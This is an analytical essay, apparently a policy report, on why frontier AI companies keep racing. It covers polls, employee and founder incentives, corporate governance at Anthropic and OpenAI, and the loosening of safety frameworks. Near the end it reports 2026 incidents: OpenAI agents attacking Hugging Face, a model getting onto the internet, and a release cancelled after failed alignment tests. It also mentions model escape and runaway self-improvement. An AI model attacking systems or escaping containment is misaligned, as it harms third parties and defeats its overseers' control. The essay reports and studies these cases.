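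He wanted to gain this time mainly through coordination, which he said would let developers do the work without giving up their commercial advantage. The only step in his plan that Anthropic took alone was to admit outside evaluators, who can check whether a company keeps to a slower pace, but admitting them doesn't itself slow the company down. So in September his answer to question 1 was yes and to question 3 mostly no.

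In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise belongs in the third row of the table because it depends on how dangerous AI is, not on what rivals do. By his own account, the condition hasn't been met. Anthropic had also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. The answer to question 3 can evidently depend on how much a company would have to slow down, since it might accept six weeks alone but not a year.

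Altman's position changed over the same months. In July, he told reporters that AI would need pacing "as the models get more capable", according to Axios. By September, he agreed with Amodei and said, "we need to pace the frontier". On 30 November, he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

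A limit on how capable AI becomes would still let developers reach that limit as fast as they could. Altman and Brockman's other proposal would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. This could slow them down before they reached the limit, if the safeguards took longer to develop than the capabilities. In the same statement, Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

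They also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control. A company could sincerely make that commitment and never slow down, as long as it remained confident that humanity would keep control, even though the wording suggests a willingness to stop whatever anyone else does. The statement also doesn't cover the hardest case, in which OpenAI has doubts about its own system and a less careful rival is close to finishing one.

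Musk and Hassabis had backed Amodei's call for pacing. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the employees' letter, commented that Hassabis was among the leaders who have publicly supported the ability to slow down, which is a weaker position than backing pacing itself.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. They want others to join them, which fits the first and second rows of the table equally well.

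### What the public says

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. It found that 64 percent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

AP-NORC's result is almost the same as that of a February survey in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The similarity is weak evidence that the summer's incidents changed few minds, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. The AP-NORC figure for "about right" comes from Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

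| | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Pew, leaving out the unsure | 75% | 23% | 2% | n/a |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | n/a |

The share answering "too fast" fell by 11 points between February and September if Pew's unsure respondents would have split like everyone else, but it barely changed if they would all have chosen one of the other two answers. Between the two surveys, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) reported a higher figure from a YouGov poll published by The Economist. All three polls found a large majority, but their results are too close, and their questions too different, to show a trend.

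Larger changes in a question's wording produce larger differences in the answers. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 chose the careful approach and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

That question ties each speed to a reason, so a voter who wanted fast progress for the sake of new medicines had no suitable answer, and neither did one who wanted to be careful and stay ahead of China. The headline also treats "careful" as if it meant "slow", but a company could be more careful without slowing its models' improvement by moving staff from its consumer products to safety testing.

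Support for a halt depends even more on what respondents think they are agreeing to. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. But in a September 2026 CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it.

Both results could be accurate. "Until safety is proven" makes a pause sound temporary, and few people want to say they would go ahead with something unproven. Taken literally, though, the phrase could mean stopping for good, since nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI is safe. Respondents who expected the proof to take six months were supporting a much shorter pause than those who expected it to take fifty years.

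None of these questions includes the drawbacks of delay. A respondent who says "too fast" might want a delay of a month or a decade, and might change their mind after learning the drawbacks.

#### Too fast for what?

People who object to the pace of AI may also be objecting to different things. In an AP-NORC poll reported by Fortune, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

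Slowing frontier AI research might not protect a truck driver's job. In Gan's model, developers that cut back on capability research use the computing power to serve more customers. If real companies did the same, they might sell existing systems more widely and replace some workers sooner. A safety researcher and a truck driver who both say AI is moving too fast could therefore disagree about a rule that limits capability research.

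Fear of extinction probably explains only part of the public's view that AI is developing too fast. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 33 percent of Americans said that the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction. That is about half the share who had said in an AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast. In the October poll, 65 percent saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs.

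The same poll suggests that people can keep using AI products and still object to the pace of development. Half of respondents said AI was good for them personally, but only 42 percent said it was good for society, so at least 8 percent think it is good for them but don't think it is good for society. One user who gave up chatbots would lose the benefit and barely affect how fast companies develop AI.

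### Who signs, who stays and who leaves

Pollsters at least tried to reach a representative sample of the public. The evidence about employees comes from people who chose to speak, and it excludes former employees.

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and called on other employees to rethink their work. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) had already described several departures from the industry in February, some in protest.

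Departures like these change the results of any survey of the remaining staff. Suppose 100 people are qualified to do frontier research and 40 of them want it to stop. If 30 of those 40 never apply or later resign, the companies will employ 70 people, of whom 10 want to stop. An accurate survey of employees would find 14 percent support for stopping, compared with 40 percent among everyone qualified.

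If step 4 is about what current participants want, 14 percent is the right figure, however it came about. But if employees' views are meant as evidence of how dangerous the technology is, the views of people who left or never joined should count too.

Not signing a letter is even harder to interpret. Some employees may have refused because they thought development should go faster, and others because they thought asking for tools was far too weak. Some may distrust the government, and some may not sign letters on any subject.

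Even sincere statements may not match what people think in private. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If they are right, public statements understate the concern. Critics suspect instead that executives exaggerate the danger to win rules that suit them, and both could be true of different people.

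Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a signature, because he gave up a job. Employees who own shares in their company may have even more to lose by leaving. But a resignation shows only how strongly one person feels. Many others might agree with Coxon but stay because they need the salary, or very few might agree with him.

### Firmer evidence

An anonymous survey of all the staff at each frontier developer, run by an outside organisation, would avoid some of these problems. It could ask the three questions at the start of this section separately and in specific terms, such as whether the company should accept a delay of one month, six months or two years, first if its rivals did the same and then if they didn't. Most of the staff would have to respond, or the survey would have the same selection problem as the letter. Surveying people who had recently left or had turned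 down job offers would give some idea of whose views were missing.

Executives' choices would be better evidence of what they want than their answers. If a company delayed a model it could have sold while its rivals carried on, that would show that its answer to question 3 was yes for a delay of that length. The delay would be weaker evidence if the model wasn't ready or the company was short of chips. Question 2 is harder to test because rivals have to slow down first. If a company then kept to the slower pace when it could have taken the lead without anyone noticing, it would belong in the second or third row of the table.

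Pollsters could ask a randomly chosen half of a sample about slowing AI in the United States alone, and the other half about slowing it everywhere. Any difference beyond sampling error would measure how much public support depends on other countries joining in. A second pair of questions could propose the same delay, with only one version mentioning medicines that would arrive later.

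## Why those wishes do not decide company policy

Even a perfect survey of staff or voters would not bind anyone at a frontier developer. The pace depends on people with particular jobs, votes and shares, most of whom have a duty to act for someone else. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought many of the terms into the open, so it makes a convenient example:

| | Should act for | What they see | What they earn | Who can remove them |
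|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trustees** | The company's public purpose | What the company and its directors show them | No stake in the company | Fellow trustees choose their successors |
| **Directors** | Shareholders, people the company affects, and the public purpose | Mostly management's reports | Fees and often shares | The trust or the shareholders |
| **Executives** | The company | Almost everything | Mostly shares | The directors |
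| **Staff** | The company | Their own projects | Salary and shares | Their managers |
| **Outside investors** | Themselves or their savers | Accounts and forecasts | Gains in the share price | Their own clients |

The public has no row in the table because it has no position in the company. People outside the company see its products, accidents and whatever it publishes. If they dislike its pace, they can stop buying from it or ask a government to intervene.

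Anthropic's stated mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, but somebody inside the company has to decide what benefits humanity. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University doubted that people immersed in Silicon Valley would even ask the right questions about this. An executive could sincerely follow the mission by racing, if they think humanity needs careful companies to stay ahead of careless ones, or by slowing down, if they think humanity needs more time.

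### What the law asks of directors

Directors of an American company owe duties to the company and its shareholders, but courts give them a lot of room to decide what serves those interests. Under the *business judgment rule*, a court presumes that directors were trying to serve the company if they informed themselves, had no personal stake in the decision and acted in good faith, and it won't second-guess the result. Directors therefore have more freedom than critics of business suggest when they claim, as they often do, that companies must by law maximise profit.

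Suppose a developer's directors delay a model for six months and give up $3 billion in sales because they think an accident could cost the company far more. A shareholder who sued them would almost certainly lose, even if their fear later looked exaggerated.

Directors have less discretion when they sell control of a company for cash. Delaware courts then expect them to seek the best price, a rule that goes back to *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum.

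Directors also have less discretion if they openly reject profit as a goal. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at the classified-ads company craigslist because its directors admitted that they weren't trying to maximise its value for shareholders. So the directors of an ordinary company can usually choose caution if they connect it to the company's long-run interests. Their legal position is weaker if they say that slowing down will permanently cost shareholders money and that they are doing it for everyone else.

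A *public benefit corporation* mostly removes this difficulty. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which also requires directors to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Directors satisfy the law if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A decision to slow down for a year would pass this test, and a decision not to slow down at all very probably would too.

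Only shareholders can enforce the balance, because the Delaware statute gives outsiders no claim against directors for neglecting the public benefit. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must hold 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic closed its first day of trading at $97.17, so about 20,600 shares would be enough. Many investors own that much stock, but they may be more inclined to complain about too much caution than too little.

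### The board that removed Altman

On paper, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit were well placed to put restraint before profit. They controlled the company that made ChatGPT and had no duty to increase investors' returns, and investors couldn't vote them out. But directors will find it hard to supervise a chief executive they rely on for information. When the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

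Altman returned five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes his return to a campaign by Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists, and employees who held valuable equity. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The directors could have refused to take him back, but they risked being left in control of a company with hardly any staff. Two of those who had removed Altman resigned instead.

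As far as the public record shows, this dispute was not about whether to release a dangerous model, so we can learn from it who could overrule the board, but not how the board would have used its power. The employees' motives are also hard to separate. They had a chance to sell shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion, but many may also have been loyal to Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly.

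In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and dropped the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can act for the public when a charity's assets are at stake, obtained conditions that go beyond the ordinary statute. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can also halt a release.

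This is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance, but its effect depends largely on what counts as a safety question. Refusing to release a model that helps people build weapons obviously counts, but doubling the computing budget for capability research might be treated as ordinary business, even though that decision sets the pace in Gan's race model.

The Foundation also isn't very separate from the company it supervises. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the time, so a slowdown could cost it money it hoped to spend on good causes.

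### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They later set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with places for five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. It holds a single share that carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove directors. Some press reports give the trust four of the seven board seats, but the Associated Press described a more complicated arrangement:

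- The trust elects three directors on its own.
- Shareholders elect three, and the founders have 50.1 percent of the votes.
- The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but a board committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that director.

The founders will probably control the committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's usual rules to give a committee seat to Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister. Kingston, a business ethics professor, says the trust "kinda" elects a majority of the board.

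If the trustees decide that Anthropic is going too fast, they can't order a slowdown. They can't dismiss the chief executive either, an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. They can replace their three directors with people who would vote for a slowdown, but they would still be one vote short of a majority. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trustees need the committee's consent to remove that director. Even if the trustees win the vote, the staff can threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did.

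The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. Employees get votes on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. He sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

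Public shareholders have less say than any of these groups. They can never hold more than 49.9 percent of the votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and the founders keep their majority until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. Investors therefore can't, on their own, elect directors who promise to go faster or slower.

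So the founders' incentives matter a great deal. Together they own about 10 percent of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They also sold more than 23 million shares in the listing for about $1.9 billion.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts Dario Amodei's holding at 245 million shares, including some options and some shares he votes by proxy. They were worth about $23.8 billion at the first day's close, so a slowdown that cut the price by a fifth would remove about $4.8 billion. Most of that loss would fall on charities, because the founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. This weakens the selfish reason to keep the share price up, but a founder who cares about what those charities could do with the money still has an unselfish one.

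### What Anthropic told its investors

Investors who can't outvote the founders can still refuse to buy shares. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. It also warned that its safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to less constrained competitors.

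These warnings are legally useful to a company that might want to slow down, because a shareholder who bought after reading them would struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden the possibility. But the warnings don't commit Anthropic to slowing down, and a prospectus lists many things that may never happen.

*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors that new models drive customers' use and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of the last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. A six-month delay wouldn't cost Anthropic all of that revenue if customers had nothing better to switch to, but OpenAI and Google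 would release new models in the meantime, and many customers would switch to them.

By early November, Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of this, $69.8 billion was due within a year. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. At that rate, a year's revenue would be about $67.8 billion, not quite enough to cover the year's commitments, even before salaries.

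Anthropic is in no danger of running out of money soon. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised roughly $105 billion more for itself in November. Together, these would cover over three years of payments at the first year's rate. But the other $826 billion in payments, spread over nine years, would come to about $92 billion a year, well above current revenue. Some of the contracts can be cancelled, but the Los Angeles Times put the value of those that can't at roughly $500 billion. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing or keep finding investors.

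More revenue doesn't strictly require more capable models. Anthropic could use the computing power to serve more customers with the models it already has, as developers do in Gan's model when a common rule slows their research. The contracts push it towards faster research only to the extent that customers insist on the newest model.

Investors may also tolerate some delay. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay on 30 November, eleven days after the listing, and its shares rose about 5 percent that day. Other news also affects a single day's price, and six weeks is a small part of what pacing might require, but there was no sign of a backlash from investors.

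OpenAI stayed private in 2026. Altman signalled that it wouldn't go ahead with a listing while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). As a private company, OpenAI has no daily share price, but it still needs capital. It was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.25 trillion, and told potential investors how fast its revenue was growing.

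### Founder control at Meta and Alphabet

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have no trust and no public benefit purpose, but their outside shareholders can't outvote the founders either. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 13 percent of Meta's shares but about 61 percent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. According to Alphabet's filings, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold less than a tenth of its shares but just over half of the votes.

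Shareholders' votes do not seem to be the main cause of haste, because if they were, these two companies should be among the slowest developers. Outside investors have sometimes wanted Meta to hold back more than Zuckerberg did. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter publicly urged him to cut staff and spend less on data centres and virtual reality. Meta cut staff soon afterwards, but its spending on data centres has since grown several-fold.

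Activist shareholders also spent years raising concerns about children's safety at Meta's annual meetings. The company resisted them, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, according to The Straits Times. Zuckerberg's votes could have defeated even a large majority of the other shareholders, though the activists may have been only a small minority.

The founders of DeepMind faced the same kind of control. After Google bought their company in 2014, they spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down.

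A founder who controls a company doesn't face one source of pressure, the threat that shareholders will replace the board, but still has rivals and may still want to beat them. Such a founder can race harder than diversified investors would like, or slow down for longer than they would allow.

### An employee with $5 million in shares

Most employees have neither a founder's votes nor a director's authority. A hypothetical engineer has $5 million in shares, $2 million of which she would forfeit if she left now. She thinks a slowdown would cut the share price by a fifth and the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. She values her own survival at $10 million, the figure Jones uses for the value of an American life.

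| Her choice | Chance that it causes the slowdown | Expected loss on shares she keeps | Other expected costs | Expected gain from her own survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cast a deciding vote for it | 100% | $1,000,000 | none | $100,000 |
| Object inside the company | 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $40,000 | $10 |
| Resign in public | 1 in 1,000 | $600 | $2,000,000 | $100 |

The $40,000 represents a 2 percent chance that objecting will get her fired and cost her the $2 million.

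The chance of losing her job deters an employee from objecting far more than the effect of a slowdown on her shares does. She has so little influence that objecting would do almost nothing to the share price.

Equity matters much more when employees act together, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. If the engineer had the deciding vote, voting for the slowdown would lose her $1 million in exchange for a personal benefit worth $100,000. On purely selfish grounds, she would vote for it only if it cut the risk by more than ten percentage points. Someone with $5 million probably values her life at more than $10 million, but even if she valued it at $50 million, she would vote no.

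The calculation changes if she cares about other people as much as herself. One percentage point of eight billion lives is 80 million, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving them is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, a very large return on $40,000. An engineer who agrees with these numbers and keeps quiet must care much less about strangers than about herself. But many real employees who keep quiet may reject the numbers. They may think their influence is closer to zero, or that a slowdown wouldn't help.

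#### If she resigns

If she quits, her employer will probably replace her. If her post stays empty for three months and her successor is 95 percent as productive, the company loses about 29 percent of her output in the first year and 5 percent a year after that. The successor may also come from a safer job elsewhere, or care less about safety than she did. This is a respectable argument for staying, but someone with $2 million in unvested shares also has a strong financial reason to accept it.

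A company can't quickly replace 700 frontier researchers if they all leave at once, which gave OpenAI's staff leverage as a group that none of them had alone. But they used it to defend their chief executive and the value of their shares. A walkout in favour of slowing down would cost each of them money, so each would be better off leaving it to the others.

The timing of a listing can make leaving harder. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, and barred most existing holders from selling the rest for up to 180 days. Under those terms, the engineer could have sold $500,000 worth in November 2026, but much of her wealth would depend on the share price until the following May.

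#### If she speaks out

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It abandoned the practice after the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed it in Vox. Confidentiality agreements can still stop employees from describing unreleased models, which are often what worries them.

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and developing AI too fast is usually legal. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their superiors. The law wouldn't obviously protect an engineer who told a newspaper that her company should slow down.

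Outside evaluators don't need shares in the company that hosts them, but they may want a job there. Karpf points out that an evaluator who has the same skills as the engineers at the next desk but earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply to join them. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company whose false accounts it approved.

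### Would shareholders prefer restraint?

Many shareholders hold diversified portfolios, so a catastrophe would destroy their other investments too. This gives them a reason to favor caution, even though the investors described so far have mostly pushed for speed.

Suppose a pension fund has $100 billion, including $2 billion in one developer. A speed-up would raise the developer's value by 10 percent, or $200 million for the fund. It would also add half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything the fund owns, an expected loss of $500 million. The fund should oppose the speed-up. A founder whose whole fortune is in the developer would gain 10 percent against an expected loss of half a percent, and should support it. With these numbers, investors should want restraint if they have less than 5 percent of their money in the developer.

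A diversified fund would also care less about who wins the race. If the developer's $200 million came entirely from rivals that the fund also owned, the fund would gain nothing. But faster AI might make other companies more productive. If the speed-up raised the value of the fund's other holdings by more than about 0.3 percent, the fund would favour going faster.

This description doesn't fit Anthropic's biggest investors very well. Amazon and Google each own a stake in the company worth more than $100 billion and also sell it computing power. AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC, which all design or make chips, joined the private placement in November. When a customer expands, a supplier that owns shares in it gains through both its sales and its shares.

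In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017) base their argument on shareholders' ethical concerns rather than their portfolios. Many people will pay more for a product that does less harm, and Hart and Zingales see no reason they should stop caring when they own shares. The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and leave good works to their shareholders. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if shareholders can undo the harm for no more than the company earned by doing it. If a factory earns $1 million from pollution that costs $10 million to clean up, its owners may prefer that it not pollute. A catastrophe that kills everyone is the extreme case, since no donation could undo it.

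They therefore propose letting shareholders vote on company policy. A small shareholder's vote is unlikely to decide the outcome, so the shareholder can expect to lose little money by voting according to conscience.

Selling shares works differently, and Hart and Zingales themselves explain why profit may win. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if it is careful and $110 if it isn't. A bidder who plans to drop the precautions offers $105. A shareholder with 1,000 shares gets an extra $5,000 by selling, and that one decision will almost certainly not change whether the bid succeeds. Enough shareholders sell that the bidder gains control and drops the precautions, even though the previous owners preferred to keep them. Hart and Zingales call this *amoral drift*.

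Anthropic's founders and trust make a hostile bid harder, including one from a reckless buyer. They would also make it impossible for public shareholders, such as a cautious pension fund, to win the kind of vote that Hart and Zingales recommend unless the founders agreed.

A company can drift even if its owners stay the same. Managers can hire people who share their priorities and promote whoever brings in revenue. Google included the motto "Don't be evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and its founders kept control after it went public. Seven years later, the Federal Trade Commission charged Google with deceiving consumers about their privacy, and Google settled without admitting wrongdoing. This is only one company, and its vague motto was much weaker than Anthropic's charter.

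The industry can become less careful even if every company keeps its principles. If two developers start at equal size, and the careful one grows by 50 percent a year while the hasty one doubles every year, the careful one will have 19 percent of their combined business after five years. Most new investors and employees will have gone to the hasty one.

This argument depends on the assumption that care slows a company's growth. Anthropic told investors that it expected the market to reward reliable and secure AI. If customers will pay enough for that, a careful developer could grow faster than its rivals. But Wang and Soni report that Anthropic also described the returns on its safety investments as unclear.

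## What companies did when safety and speed conflicted

The leaders of frontier developers have a good deal of legal freedom to slow down. If competition and investors push them to hurry anyway, three things should be visible in what the companies have done:

- They should weaken safety commitments that rivals don't match.
- They should cut testing short before launches.
- They should rarely accept a delay that costs them market position.

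Amodei is more hopeful and expects what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If this effect is as strong as he thinks, restraint at one company should spread to others.

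A short pause is compatible with either view. In Gan's model, a racing developer loses 2.75 percent of its expected payoff per month from waiting alone, so a pause of 11 days would reduce the payoff by about 1 percent and one of six weeks by about 3.8 percent. If 11 days of repairs cut the cumulative hazard by more than 0.01, a developer that cared only about its own profits should make them. Better evidence against the argument would be a company that held back a product for months, despite customer demand, while its rivals carried on, or rivals that slowed down after learning that one of them had.

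### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which models are too dangerous to release without extra protection. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this new clause.

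OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would have to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

These conditions still allow a company to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50 percent. Most people who want that help can now get it from the rival. OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 60 percent, add little to the total danger, and still be more protective than the rival. If every developer reasoned this way, safeguards across the industry would fall toward the level of the least careful developer.

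The argument is reasonable for misuse but much weaker for systems that act on their own, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model less dangerous. If two companies' models each have an independent 2 percent chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is almost 4 percent.

The clause might also discourage recklessness, since firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep each other slow by threatening to speed up. But that threat works because carrying it out would hurt the rival a lot. A company that has already released a model with weak safeguards would lose little if OpenAI slightly loosened its own.

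The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar condition. Google described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less for society unless every developer with equally capable models adopts them. It said its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar protections. For example, if four companies guard their models perfectly against theft and a fifth doesn't guard an equally dangerous one, a thief will target the fifth. OpenAI's clause is about relaxing requirements it already has, whereas Google left open whether it would adopt some of its protections at all.

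Anthropic initially made a firmer promise, committing in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up with its models. It also promised to define each level of safeguards before reaching the level below it.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that by May 2025, Anthropic had released Claude 4 Opus under its third level of safeguards without defining the fourth, even though it had promised to. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy does say which capabilities would require the fourth level. According to Obsolete, there were no detailed tests to warn the company when a model was getting close to those capabilities.

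That change might have been a sensible correction to an early draft, and nothing in the exchange shows that competition caused it. The February 2026 revision is harder to explain without competition. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

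In *Racing to the Precipice*, the strongest team is only as careful as its lead allows, and Anthropic's new policy works in much the same way. It leaves the company free to race when the competition is closest, which is when race models predict the least care. There is a respectable argument for the change, which is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the lead to careless ones. That argument is also step 2 of the case about racing, so a company that accepts it is behaving as that case predicts.

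### Testing and outside grades

The evidence that companies cut back their testing is weaker. In 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Fortune reported that OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework also stopped requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and made them a voluntary consideration.

A shorter review can be as good as a longer one. OpenAI had moved towards automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews, and a computer can run tests in an afternoon that would take a team weeks. Determining whether OpenAI gave up safety for speed would require knowing which problems the longer reviews caught and whether the shorter ones still caught them.

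For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control or another existential catastrophe.

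The three companies with the best grades were also among the strongest commercially, which suggests that care doesn't always weaken a company's market position. But the grades can't establish which came first. Careful practice may attract customers and staff, or rich companies may find it easier to pay for safety teams and long reports. The indicators also reflect the institute's own view of what companies should do, and the December grades came before the conduct that would best test whether care weakens market position.

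### The pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses affected *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a developer trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. One affected *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.

| What the company held back | Trigger | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models for release | Hugging Face breach and Astra's cyber capabilities | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, other research and products |
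| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | The same | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Security review after a summer of incidents | Several weeks | Model releases |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A model got onto the internet | 11 days | Product launches |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Cancelled | Work on the same base model |
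| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic: use of a new model to improve its successors | Fear of runaway self-improvement | 14 days per model | Safety and security research |

#### OpenAI in August

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then resumed one kind of work at a time, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 7 August, it concluded that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, and applied its strictest controls to work on that model.

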